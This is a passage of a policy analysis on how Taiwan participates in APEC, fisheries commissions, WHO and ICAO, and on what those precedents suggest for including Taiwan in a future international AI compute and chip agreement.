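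The closest modern test is the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain that is also open to separate customs territories. China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other in September 2021, much as both had been seeking to join GATT in 1992. Beijing immediately opposed Taiwan's application, and by the end of 2025 the members had not opened entry talks with either applicant. Taiwan is eligible as a separate customs territory, but the members have not found an order of admission that they are willing to propose to Beijing. Relations across the strait have also worsened. Hsieh cites a former Taiwanese foreign minister's memoir for the claim that Wang Yi, now China's foreign minister, quietly endorsed Singapore's 2013 trade agreement with Taiwan. A similar endorsement seems unlikely under Lai Ching-te.

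Beijing still wants better AI chips, and Washington controls access to them. The United States could offer to relax its export controls if China accepted limits on how the chips are used and let Taiwan join as a territory that regulates chips. That would resemble the 1992 exchange, with chips in place of entry to GATT. But many of the American officials who would most want to include Taiwan would probably also be the least willing to allow chip sales to China.

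## Taking part in APEC as an economy

Beijing and Taipei joined Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) ten years before they joined the WTO. APEC is a forum in which 21 members around the Pacific discuss trade and growth. It calls its members "economies", so they do not have to agree on which of them are states. Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei. The arrangement has lasted 35 years. In November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, and an envoy of President Lai Ching-te attended, although Beijing refuses to talk to Lai.

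### How APEC admitted three members at once

APEC began in November 1989 with 12 members, not including China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. Taiwanese business leaders were already lobbying for a place. In April 1989, according to the Global Taiwan Institute, the businessman C. F. Koo proposed Taiwan's membership to the Australian envoy Richard Woolcott, who took up the idea.

In July 1990 APEC's ministers described the group as a "non-formal forum for consultations" and agreed to seek terms on which China, Taiwan and Hong Kong could join at the same time. *Hong Kong's Participation in APEC* (1991), an official paper from the negotiations, quotes both statements. It also sets out Hong Kong's plan to declare on entry that it was taking part as an economy, and to use the name "Hong Kong, China" after the handover in 1997.

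Beijing suggested that China join APEC as a member while Taiwan and Hong Kong attended as observers, but the existing members wanted both to take part fully, without prejudice to Beijing's claims. Richard Solomon, then the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, recalled in the Taipei Times that the constant question was whether China would agree. Negotiators then bargained over how to describe Taiwan. Chiang Pin-kung, a Taiwanese trade official at the time, called the outcome a compromise between Taiwan's economic strength and "international reality".

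Chu (2016), in *No Need to Beg China?*, argues that Taiwan's admission depended on changes in Taiwan, in its surroundings and in the diplomacy, and not only on Beijing's attitude. The timing supports her argument because Beijing, as with GATT, was not yet a member and could not vote against Taiwan. A newcomer today would need Beijing's agreement, since Beijing is now a member and APEC's later membership rules require a consensus of all existing members.

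China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined APEC in Seoul in November 1991. The joint statement that APEC (1991) issued there lists ministers from the "People's Republic of China", "Hong Kong" and "Chinese Taipei". It places Chinese Taipei under T, between Singapore and Thailand.

### What is written down and what is custom

Taiwan and China entered APEC under separate memoranda of understanding. According to a statement from Taiwan's foreign ministry, reported by Taiwan News before an APEC trade meeting in May 2026, Taiwan's memorandum does not mention the one-China principle and provides for Taiwan to take part on an equal basis with other members. In China's memorandum, APEC was "taking note of" the principle, which the ministry says is not the same as accepting it. Each government can therefore cite its own memorandum without having had to sign the other's.

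Taiwan joined APEC as Chinese Taipei at China's request, as The Diplomat (2011) notes. Taiwan's Olympic committee had already accepted the name in 1981. In English, "Chinese" can refer to a culture or to a country, but the Chinese language distinguishes the two. Taipei writes *Zhonghua Taibei*, in which "Chinese" has a broad cultural sense, while Beijing's lists of APEC members use *Zhongguo Taibei*, or "Taipei, China".

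By the usual account, the memorandum also limits which officials may attend. Taiwan sends ministers who handle economic affairs to ministerial meetings. Its foreign minister and deputy foreign minister do not attend, but lower-ranking foreign ministry officials may join the delegation.

Taiwan's president does not attend APEC leaders' summits. This best-known restriction cannot come from the express terms of 1991, because APEC held no leaders' summits until 1993. The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Attending the APEC Summit, Too* (2023) calls it an "unwritten rule" that a civilian leads the delegation instead of a head of state. Taipei chooses the envoy, usually a former official or a business executive. No published text specifies how far the host may object to that choice or how the host must deliver the invitation.

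### Shanghai in 2001 and Beijing in 2014

These gaps led to a dispute when China first hosted the summit, in Shanghai in October 2001. President Chen Shui-bian chose Li Yuan-zu, a former vice-president, to represent Taiwan. Beijing rejected him, saying Taiwan should send someone responsible for economic affairs. When Taiwan's economics minister, Lin Hsin-i, tried to answer a question about the dispute at a joint news conference, China's foreign minister cut him off. Taiwan did not attend the leaders' summit.

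Within a month, in November, Lin signed Taiwan's terms of entry to the WTO in Doha. Beijing still disliked Chen's government as much as it had in October, but the WTO meeting was in Qatar and members had already agreed Taiwan's terms.

Beijing's objection to Li does not seem to have been based on a fixed rule about rank. Lien Chan, another former vice-president, attended five summits in a row from 2008, when Ma Ying-jeou was president and relations with Beijing were much better. Li was a legal scholar with no economic portfolio, but Lien was mainly a politician.

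When China hosted again in 2014, in Beijing, a Chinese official delivered Taiwan's invitation by hand. Ma wanted to attend himself, but Beijing refused, so he sent Vincent Siew, also a former vice-president, who met Xi. Ma and Xi met a year later in Singapore, but not at an APEC event. Even when relations were at their best, Beijing was flexible about the envoy's rank but would not let Taiwan's president attend.

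### Shenzhen in 2026

APEC members agreed in November 2024 that China would host in 2026. They decided by consensus, so Taiwan had some leverage at that point. Taiwan was worried about safety because China had issued guidelines that June allowing the death penalty in extreme cases for "diehard" supporters of Taiwan's independence. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Apec representative says no handshake or dialogue with China's Xi*, Hsu Szu-chien, a Taiwanese national security official, said the consensus meant that Beijing had made promises in response to members' concerns.

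Taipei and Beijing then held 17 rounds of talks on equal participation and on delegates' safety and freedom of movement, according to a Taiwanese official in Fakti's *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*. More than 400 people from over 25 Taiwanese ministries and agencies travelled to China for APEC meetings during the year. The labour and finance ministers attended their meetings without incident, but in September China blocked the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, from a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, for what the official called political reasons. The memorandum is usually understood to allow Taiwan to send economics ministers.

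Taiwan's invitation to the summit came by email. Taipei had asked Beijing to follow the 2014 practice, and on 3 November Taiwan's premier said the government was still seeking a formal invitation, according to Soha's *Nhân vật sừng sỏ xuất hiện tại APEC* (2026). Eight days later, Lai's office named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as envoy. It also asked for a written guarantee that the delegation could attend every meeting "under conditions of equality, dignity and security" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy*, 2026).

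Beijing restated its conditions in its replies but used different names for Taiwan. A spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office said "Chinese Taipei" could attend if it followed the one-China principle and APEC's memoranda and practices. The foreign ministry made the same offer to representatives of the "Taiwan region" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026), which is not Taiwan's name in APEC. Lai's office insisted that Taiwan's attendance had nothing to do with the one-China principle. Taipei had also complained repeatedly of attempts to "belittle" its attendance (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*), but it still sent Shih.

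Shih's reception was mostly proper and sometimes warm. *APEC峰會今登場 施振榮與習近平、蒲亭握手致意* (許, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, notes that a Chinese foreign ministry official met him at the airport. This mattered to Taipei, which had asked Beijing to keep APEC separate from cross-strait relations and would have seen a greeting from the Taiwan Affairs Office as a breach of that request. At lunch, Shih joked that he was not at all used to such courtesy.

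At the welcome dinner that evening, a band played a well-known Taiwanese song as Stan Shih came in, but an announcer got his name wrong, according to 世界新聞網's *APEC晚宴 習近平主動與施振榮握手合影*. Xi offered his hand, and the two posed for a photograph. According to 聯合新聞網's *APEC晚宴…施振榮大合照站後排左二 與習近平握手合影*, the organisers put Taiwan's delegation at table 27 of 38, in the last row.

For the summit session the next day, Shih entered second, after Hong Kong's chief executive. Beijing could present that order as two Chinese regions arriving together, though it may only have reflected protocol, since neither man was a head of state. Shih sat between Singapore and Thailand, the same position Taiwan had in the 1991 statement's list. His delegation counted exchanges with at least 13 other leaders by the end of the dinner. On his return he said Taiwan had taken part on an equal footing, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán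 asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026), but it was unclear whether he and Xi had discussed anything of substance.

Relations were at least as bad in 2026 as in 2001, yet this time Taiwan attended. Taipei had picked an envoy who was hard to refuse, a businessman who had already done the job in 2007. Beijing had given assurances in order to become host, and it probably did not want a quarrel over Taiwan to spoil a summit with Donald Trump. None of this guarantees Taiwan a place next time. The Taiwanese official said the emailed invitation and the exclusion of Kung would set no precedent. But much of APEC's arrangement for Taiwan consists of precedents, and a future host could cite both.

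### Whether an "economy" could accept binding duties

APEC works by consensus and its declarations create no legal obligations, which is probably a large part of why the formula has lasted. Beijing gives up little by letting Taiwan endorse a non-binding text, and Taipei can accept an awkward name because the text doesn't limit what it does at home. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that the 21 members adopted a "Shenzhen Outlook" at a summit that also discussed AI. Taiwan could join in adopting it without raising the question of who would enforce it on the island.

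A compute agreement could place binding duties on participants that join as "economies". WTO members accept such duties from a "customs territory", and the agreement could define an economy by a similar test. But it would have to add what APEC lacks, including a text that creates obligations, a way to settle disputes, and an official with authority to sign.

Following APEC's customs would complicate Taiwan's signing of the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can normally bind a state without showing written authority. If negotiators copied APEC's attendance rules, Taiwan's president and foreign minister would be absent, and an economics minister would have to bring a document authorising the signature. Beijing might object to the titles on that document, but Lin's signature in Doha suggests that other governments would find a way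 to accept it.

APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme for protecting personal data, are the closest it has come to enforceable duties. Taiwan joined the scheme in 2018 as Chinese Taipei. Companies volunteer for certification by an approved auditor, and a regulator at home can punish them if they break the rules. A chip registry could work similarly, with TSMC letting an approved auditor check its production records and Taiwanese law penalising false entries. This is attractive because it would require very little of Taiwan as a government, but that is also its weakness. If Taipei repealed the law or TSMC gave up its certificate, other governments would have no legal claim against Taiwan, so compulsory inspections would need a more binding commitment.

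In 2022 Taiwan, the United States and five other participants set up a forum for the privacy scheme outside APEC, and China has no vote in it. A compute agreement could not exclude China so easily, because its registry would need to include China's chips.

Taiwan's place at APEC also does not bring it into talks between the great powers. While Shih was in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed AI without him, and Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

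### A technical body based in China

Beijing might want a compute agreement's technical body, or at least some of its meetings, in China. In 2025 it proposed Shanghai as the seat of a new organisation for AI cooperation. As host, Beijing would control entry, as Cameroon did at the WTO conference. It used that power in Guangzhou, where Kung formally kept his right to attend but could not exercise it. A chip registry would need officials from Kung's ministry at its meetings, because the ministry administers Taiwan's export controls on advanced technology.

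The negotiations also took time, with seventeen rounds in two years for meetings whose dates everyone knew in advance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require access for a surprise inspection within 24 hours. If Taiwanese inspectors had to settle their titles and safety with Beijing before each trip to a Chinese data centre, they would arrive too late.

Permanent staff would face a greater risk than summit delegates. An engineer from Taiwan might live in Shanghai for years, under courts that can treat support for Taiwan's independence as a serious crime. Taiwan's government might not let the engineer go, since people who work on certain government-funded core technologies must get permission before travelling to China. The body's files would need protection too, because they would include TSMC's production records.

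A seat in a third country would avoid many of these problems, although inspectors would still have to enter China. If Beijing insisted on hosting, a bare duty to admit delegates would not be enough. The agreement could also take invitations out of the host's hands and protect delegates from arrest:

> **Hosting (illustration).** The Secretariat shall issue all invitations, in the names used in this Agreement. The host shall admit every person a Party appoints and shall not arrest or prosecute that person for any past statement or official act. If the host refuses such a person entry, the Secretariat shall move the meeting.

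A meeting can move to another country if its host refuses to admit a participant. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. But an inspection of a Chinese data centre has to take place in China, so if Beijing turned away a Taiwanese inspector, the agreement would have to treat this as a failure to admit the inspection team, with the same consequences.

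## Joining fisheries commissions as a "fishing entity"

Taiwan and Beijing both have a vote and binding duties in several fisheries commissions, whereas APEC includes both but puts no binding duties on either. The commissions set catch limits on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. These limits would fail without Taiwan, which has one of the world's largest long-distance fishing fleets, because other fleets would have little reason to keep to a limit that Taiwanese boats ignored. A compute agreement that left out TSMC would have much the same problem.

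### The 1995 formula

The term "fishing entity" comes from the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a treaty on managing tuna and other fish that cross maritime boundaries. Under Article 1(3), in the text published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the agreement "applies mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) "to other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". The article does not mention Taiwan or define "fishing entity".

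Under Article 1(2), international organisations and certain self-governing territories can become parties, and the term "States Parties" then includes them. Article 1(3) gives fishing entities no such route, so the agreement is written to apply to Taiwan but doesn't let it join.

Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, describes the agreement as a way for fishing entities to take part in separate regional commissions. Each commission had to work out for itself how Taiwan would accept its rules.

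### The western and central Pacific

The clearest example is the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, adopted in 2000, which created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). According to a State Department analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Convention Concerning Migratory Fish Stock in the Pacific Ocean* (2005), Taiwan had the region's second-largest fleet and had to take part in the commission's decisions for the resulting limits to bind its boats. But several governments, "not least China", did not accept that Taiwan could be a party to a treaty.

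The negotiators distinguished a "Contracting Party" from a "member of the Commission" and attached the basic rights and duties to membership. Taiwan is a member but, unlike the member states, not a Contracting Party.

Taiwan joined in two steps. In September 2000, as Chinese Taipei, it signed a separate document, the WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), declaring that it intended to accept the rules once it had met its domestic legal requirements. The only other signatory was the conference's chairman, so no government had to sign anything with Taipei. After the convention came into force in 2004, its Annex I let a fishing entity agree "to be bound by the regime established by this Convention" by sending a written instrument to New Zealand, the depositary. Taiwan did so in November 2004, a month before the commission first met. It can withdraw on a year's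 notice, as a party can.

Taiwan can block the commission from dividing up the total catch or adopting a budget, because both require consensus. Most other important decisions need the support of three-quarters of the members that belong to a Pacific islands fisheries agency and three-quarters of those that don't. Revising an annex also requires consensus, so the other members could not revise Annex I to reduce Taiwan's rights without its agreement.

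French Polynesia and other territories have a weaker position in the same commission. They need authorisation from the state responsible for their foreign affairs, and they may speak but cannot vote or block a consensus. Taiwan joined through its own instrument, and the convention did not require Beijing's authorisation.

Only parties to the convention can invite new states to join, choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director, and the chair and vice-chair must come from among them. Annex I also states that Taiwan's participation is "solely for the purposes of this Convention", which makes that participation harder to cite elsewhere as evidence of statehood.

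Members other than Taiwan settle disputes with each other through the procedures of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which were designed mainly for states. If a dispute involves a fishing entity and talks fail, either side can send it to final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that administers such cases. In principle, Taiwan and Beijing could therefore each take the other to arbitration without the other's agreement.

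### Other commissions, other arrangements

The formula varies with the age of each treaty and its ties to the UN.

| Commission | Taiwan's position | Can Taiwan vote? | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Central Pacific | Member but not a party | Yes | Yes |
| North Pacific | Member but not a party | Yes | Yes |
| Inter-American (eastern Pacific) | Member but not a party | Yes | Yes |
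| Southern bluefin tuna | Member of an "Extended Commission" | Yes | No |
| Atlantic tuna | Cooperating non-party | No | Yes |
| Indian Ocean tuna | Invited experts | No | Yes |

The North Pacific commission largely follows the WCPFC model. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times in 2013 that Taiwan could vote there but could not provide the chair or vice-chairs. The Inter-American commission adopted a new convention in 2003 that also lets a fishing entity commit itself in writing and become a member.

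The southern bluefin commission's treaty was older and open only to states. In 2001 its members created an Extended Commission without amending the treaty, and Taiwan joined the new body the following year as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan". The Extended Commission does most of the practical work, and its decisions become those of the original commission unless that commission decides otherwise. A later CCSBT measure still refers to the "Contracting Parties" and the "Member of the Extended Commission" separately. Beijing's absence probably explains why Taiwan could use a name with "Taiwan" in it. Governments that had already concluded a compute agreement without Taiwan could use the same arrangement to avoid reopening the text.

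The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has taken much longer. Taiwan noted in its *Statement of Chinese Taipei on the Convention Amendment* (ICCAT, 2019) that it had been a cooperating non-party for more than 20 years. It attends meetings and follows the commission's rules but has no vote. In 2019 the commission adopted a protocol that would let Taiwan take part in decisions and give it most of a member's rights and duties.

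The protocol's depositary is the head of FAO, which belongs to a UN system that treats Taiwan as a province of China. The fishing-entity annex in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2023) avoids this problem: Taiwan would send its commitment to ICCAT's executive secretary instead, who would also pass notices between Taiwan and the parties. A compute agreement could use its secretariat in the same way, even if the UN Secretary-General were its depositary.

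Some governments worried that other entities might use the annex. ICCAT's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Working Group on Convention Amendment* (2018) describes how negotiators settled this with a separate resolution, based on an American draft, which they would adopt with the amendments. The annex covers only a fishing entity that had cooperating status by 10 July 2013, and ICCAT's draft of the resolution (2019) confirms that Chinese Taipei is the only one that qualifies. Beijing sent foreign ministry officials to the 2018 meeting, which suggests that it treated the annex as more than a fisheries matter.

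The protocol does not appear to be in force. It needs acceptance by three-quarters of ICCAT's parties, or nearly 40 of the some 50 listed on its signature pages. ICCAT lists only seven acceptances, the latest dated 30 December 2025, and three newer parties that count as having accepted when they joined. Guatemala and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which both recognise Taiwan, are not on the list, so hostility to Taiwan is unlikely to be the only reason for the delay. In ICCAT's *BBNJ Agreement* (2025), the commission's chair complained that its members had been much quicker to ratify a newer UN treaty on ocean biodiversity. Taiwan is still waiting for a vote that the commission agreed to give it in 2019, which strengthens the case for settling its terms in the original text of a compute agreement.

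Taiwan has even less access to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, although its boats catch a great deal of tuna there. The commission was set up under FAO's constitution, and only members of FAO or the wider UN system can join, so Taiwan can only send invited experts. Its members would have to change the commission's legal foundation to admit Taiwan. ICCAT only uses FAO's head as its depositary, so a clause specifying where to send Taiwan's letter can get around the problem.

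### The 2005 sanction

ICCAT has penalised Taiwan for failing to meet its duties. In November 2005 it concluded that Taiwanese boats had caught too much bigeye tuna in the Atlantic and reported some of it as coming from other oceans. It cut Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 by 72 per cent, from 16,500 tonnes to 4,600. Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred large fishing boats and tightened its monitoring of the rest, and ICCAT did not extend the cut to 2007.

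Taiwan was not a party to the Atlantic convention and had no vote on the decision. It complied because its industry needed legal access to the fish and to buyers, above all in Japan. If it had defied the commission, members could have restricted imports of its catch.

Later reforms followed pressure from the European Union. In October 2015 it gave Taiwan a "yellow card", a formal warning that it might ban Taiwanese seafood because Taipei was not doing enough against illegal fishing. Taiwan's legislature passed a new law on distant-water fishing in 2016, with much heavier fines, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019. Both episodes show that Taipei can change its law and impose the new rules on a powerful industry. They are weaker evidence that commission membership caused the change, since the threat of a ban may have been enough.

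That threat would work differently with chips. In 2005 other fleets could catch the tuna that Taiwan's boats gave up, but no other company could now quickly replace TSMC's output, so governments that punished Taiwan by cutting its chip production would also hurt their own AI companies. Withholding new lithography machines would do less immediate damage to customers, though it would eventually reduce the supply of chips.

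### A "chip-producing entity" clause

A compute agreement could copy the Pacific formula by making Taiwan a member with duties and a vote but not a party. No existing draft has such a clause. It might read:

> **Chip-producing entities (illustration).** The authority that regulates AI chip production in an area named in Annex II may agree to be bound by the regime established by this Agreement by delivering a written instrument to the Secretariat. It shall then have the rights and duties of a Member, including in decision-making, and Members shall trade with it as with a Party. This Article applies only for the purposes of this Agreement.

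The clause must use the word "authority" because TSMC is itself an entity that produces chips. Otherwise Beijing could argue that a company had joined, and other governments would have no promise from Taipei. The sentence on trade would override the presumption against sales to non-parties in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The WCPFC convention is more generous to non-parties than that draft, giving those that cooperate benefits in proportion to their compliance.

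Inspection is the hardest part to copy. The 1995 formula covers boats on the high seas, where an inspector can board a Taiwanese vessel without entering territory that Beijing claims. TSMC's fabs are on land, so the clause would depend on the model rule that makes Taipei's consent to inspections sufficient. Beijing would find that rule harder to accept than a boarding at sea.

Taiwan's status has complicated inspections even at sea. The boarding procedures that WCPFC adopted in 2006 apply between a party and a fishing entity only if the party notifies the commission that it accepts this. The book *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries* describes the resulting legal status as confusing. A chip registry could not work if each government chose whether to exchange inspections with Taiwan. Inspectors employed by the agreement's technical body would avoid the problem if all members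 accepted their findings.

A vote would matter less under the Scher draft than in a fisheries commission, because the Executive Council would make the main decisions. To copy the Pacific model, negotiators would have to give members a say in production caps and equipment sales, though they could still reserve some posts for parties. Taiwan could probably accept being ineligible for the chair. The choice of headquarters would matter more than in a fisheries commission, since a host could keep Taiwanese officials out. The choice of director would also matter more if the director controlled inspections and saw TSMC's data.

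For disputes, Taiwan would want the WCPFC rule that either side can start arbitration. Under ICCAT's 2019 protocol both sides must agree to it, so Beijing could decline. But arbitration can take years, and a fab may need a replacement machine within weeks. WCPFC also lets a member ask a panel to review a commission decision. The member must apply within 30 days, and the panel must report within 30 days of the end of its hearing. That timetable suits a dispute over a refused machine better, but the panel can only recommend a change, so a panel for chip disputes would need the power to suspend a refusal.

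The fisheries commissions are better evidence than the WTO that Beijing can accept Taiwan in a body Beijing helps to found. China and Taiwan both took part in the Pacific negotiations from the 1990s. China abstained when the conference adopted the convention by 19 votes to 2, but had joined by the end of 2004. It also helped negotiate the North Pacific convention, and both China and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" signed the final act of the conference that founded SPRFMO, the South Pacific fisheries body (SPRFMO, 2023).

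Beijing had no veto over the Pacific convention, though, and the other governments could have gone ahead without it, which would not be possible with a compute agreement. The stakes were also lower. A division director from Taiwan's Fisheries Agency led its delegation to the Pacific commission's 21st meeting, in Fiji, according to WCPFC's list of participants, and Beijing could treat his presence as a matter of managing tuna. It would find it harder to treat a Taiwanese official's vote on the chips available to China's army as a merely technical matter.

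## Attending health, aviation and AI bodies by invitation

Taiwan holds its seat in the Pacific fisheries commission under a treaty annex that the other members cannot revise without Taiwan's agreement. Since 1971, it has been able to attend the UN's health and aviation assemblies only when individual officials sent it a letter of invitation, and they could choose not to invite it again.

### Eight letters from the World Health Organization

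In 1972 the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) followed Resolution 2758 and gave China's seat to Beijing. Taiwan began campaigning in 1997 to return as an observer, which may speak but not vote. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) traces the campaign through official records and nine interviews. Taiwan's diplomatic partners repeatedly asked the assembly to invite it, under names that became more modest over time, from "Republic of China (Taiwan)" to "Taiwan, health entity", but none of the requests succeeded. In 2007 President Chen Shui-bian applied for full membership as "Taiwan", and some governments that had backed the observer bids refused to support him.

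On 28 April 2009 WHO's secretariat faxed an invitation to the "Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" for the following month's assembly. Taiwan's health minister attended, and his delegation could join debates and side meetings. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, renewed the invitation every year until 2016. Observer status has no legal standing under WHO's constitution, so Taiwan had no right to be invited again.

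WHO invites some observers one year at a time, including the Red Cross federation and the Order of Malta. A Taiwanese professor of international law told the Taipei Times in 2011 that Taiwan's case was different because Beijing reviewed Taiwan's invitation each year, while WHO invited the others without consulting an outside government.

Chan signed the last letter on 6 May 2016, two weeks before Tsai Ing-wen succeeded Ma Ying-jeou as president. In the text published by Taiwan's Central News Agency, Chan cited Resolution 2758 and WHO's 1972 resolution, and invited Taiwan "in line with the One-China principle as reflected therein". She gave it three days to register. According to the Liberty Times (2016), the seven earlier invitations had not included this wording. Chan said the one-China principle had always been the basis for inviting Taiwan, Chiang, Tai and colleagues (2016) reported.

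Tzeng, Chiang and Hsu (2016) report in *Taiwan delivers protest letter to WHA over 'one China' reference* that Tsai's new health minister went to Geneva and delivered a written protest against the wording. Taipei used the invitation but rejected its terms, and WHO did not send another.

The World Health Assembly turned Taiwan away on its opening day in 2017 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017) and has done so every year since. The tenth refusal came on 18 May 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* describes the usual procedure, in which two governments speak for inviting Taiwan and two against. Palau and Paraguay spoke for Taiwan, and China and Pakistan spoke against. The assembly's president, the health minister of the Dominican Republic, then kept the proposal off the agenda. His country had recognised Taiwan until 2018. China's delegate said Beijing did not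 agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*).

### The 2005 memorandum

On 14 May 2005, several years before the first invitation, China and WHO's secretariat signed a memorandum of understanding that gave Beijing a say over WHO's contacts with Taiwan. Taiwan was not a party. Neither signatory has published the text, so outsiders know it mainly from officials' descriptions and a WHO document on how to implement it.

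An official of the Kuomintang, the party that favours closer ties with the mainland, obtained an account of the contents from Beijing and described them to the Taipei Times that month. The official said WHO could invite Taiwanese experts individually to technical meetings, send its own staff to Taiwan, and help in a serious outbreak. The experts could say they came from "Taiwan, China". Taiwan's government, then led by Chen, objected that Beijing had no right to make arrangements on Taiwan's behalf.

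Herington and Lee describe a more restrictive arrangement in which Taiwanese officials could attend technical meetings only in a personal capacity and with approval from Beijing's health ministry. WHO also agreed not to invite anyone of director-general rank or above. Taiwanese representatives attended only 21 of about a thousand WHO technical meetings between 2005 and 2008.

*Taiwan Does Not Plan to Release WHO-PRC MOU*, a leaked 2005 cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, records American diplomats urging Taipei not to publish the memorandum. They described it as part of a package that would bring Taiwan into the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules for reporting outbreaks, and feared that publication would wreck the deal. A Taiwanese vice-minister told them "we hate" the name "Taiwan, China", but promised to keep the memorandum confidential. On this account, the United States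 was willing to let Beijing control some of Taiwan's access in return for better information about disease.

The memorandum remained in use after Taiwan became an observer. In 2011 a leaked WHO procedure required staff to call Taiwan a province of China, although WHO's invitations to the assembly used the name "Chinese Taipei". When Taipei raised the memorandum in 2020, a Chinese spokesperson defended the arrangement, saying that Taiwanese experts could take part smoothly in WHO's technical work under the one-China principle, according to The Star's *China's Foreign Ministry underlines one-China principle on WHO affairs* (2020).

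### A guest at the aviation assembly

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, holds an assembly every three years. Taiwan has attended one since 1971, in 2013. The president of ICAO's council, Roberto Kobeh González, invited experts or officials from the "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration" to attend "as my guests", according to a copy of the letter quoted in the Taipei Times.

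Washington had wanted Taiwan to be an observer, and Beijing proposed the lesser status of guest. The Taipei Times reported that Kobeh told Taiwanese reporters he had acted "at the suggestion of the government of China". China Daily's *Taiwan invited to attend civil aviation assembly* (2013) reported that China's aviation authority said the arrangement depended on not creating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan". Lin Chia-lung, an opposition legislator who became foreign minister in 2024, complained that other organisations would now expect invitations to Taiwan to go through Beijing.

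ICAO did not invite Taiwan to the next assembly, in September 2016. ICAO's communications chief said China had asked for Taiwan to be invited in 2013, but "there are no such arrangements for this one", according to ABS-CBN's *UN aviation agency snubs Taiwan amid impasse with China*.

Taiwan again asked to attend as a guest in 2025, when the assembly met in Montreal from 23 September to 3 October. Ten of Taiwan's 12 diplomatic partners called for its inclusion, and the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the assembly there was "no room for politics" on the matter, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan was still excluded. Its aviation authority alone manages the airspace around the island, where there were 1.64 million flights in 2024, the newspaper also reported.

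### Do the dates follow Taiwan's elections?

The Kuomintang's main rival is the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has traditionally favoured independence. Taiwan's access to the two assemblies has changed with the party in power.

| President of Taiwan | World Health Assembly | ICAO assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Teng-hui, Kuomintang (to 2000) | Refused from 1997 | Absent |
| Chen Shui-bian, DPP (2000–2008) | Refused | Absent |
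| Ma Ying-jeou, Kuomintang (2008–2016) | Invited 2009–2016 | Guest in 2013, absent in 2010 |
| Tsai Ing-wen, DPP (2016–2024) | Attended in 2016 on the letter sent under Ma, then refused | Absent |
| Lai Ching-te, DPP (since 2024) | Refused | Absent |

WHO began inviting Taiwan to its assembly within a year of the presidency passing to Ma's Kuomintang, and stopped within a year of it passing to Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party. Two changes of party are a small sample, and a Kuomintang president was not enough on his own, since Lee's Kuomintang government had sought access and failed. Beijing's condition was acceptance of the 1992 Consensus, which Ma endorsed and Tsai did not.

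Herington and Lee give some credit to Taiwan's long health campaign, which kept attention on the issue after the SARS epidemic of 2003. They doubt that warmer relations alone would have produced an invitation. But the Covid-19 pandemic did not bring Taiwan back in 2020, which suggests that medical need was not decisive.

Officials' statements are better evidence than the dates. ICAO attributed the 2013 invitation to a request from China. In 2005 China's health minister said that Taiwan was not qualified to attend the health assembly even as an observer, according to UNPO's *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*. Taiwan attended four years later, when Ma was in office.

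Beijing says openly that access depends on politics. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Taiwan's attendance requires the central government's approval and that the DPP's "separatist stance" had removed the "political foundation" for it. OCAC News reported that Taipei's foreign ministry attributed the invitations to Taiwan's needs, international support and goodwill on both sides of the strait, and said they had nothing to do with the one-China principle. Chan's last letter contradicts that claim about the one-China principle, though Taipei never accepted her wording.

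WHO's principal legal adviser has also cited the UN and WHO resolutions on China's seat as a reason not to invite Taiwan. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* replies that neither WHO nor Chinese officials said Taiwan's attendance from 2009 to 2016 violated those resolutions.

### What Taiwan lost and what it kept

Without an invitation, Taiwan's health minister cannot speak in the assembly or lobby other ministers there as a delegate. The loss of technical information is harder to measure, because Taiwan had limited access even as an observer. In 2011 it applied to join 21 WHO working panels and technical activities. WHO approved eight, rejected nine and did not answer the other four, according to Herington and Lee. A former Taiwanese health attaché told the Taipei Times that experts had attended more meetings before 2008, when Taipei began putting more effort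 into getting a seat at the assembly.

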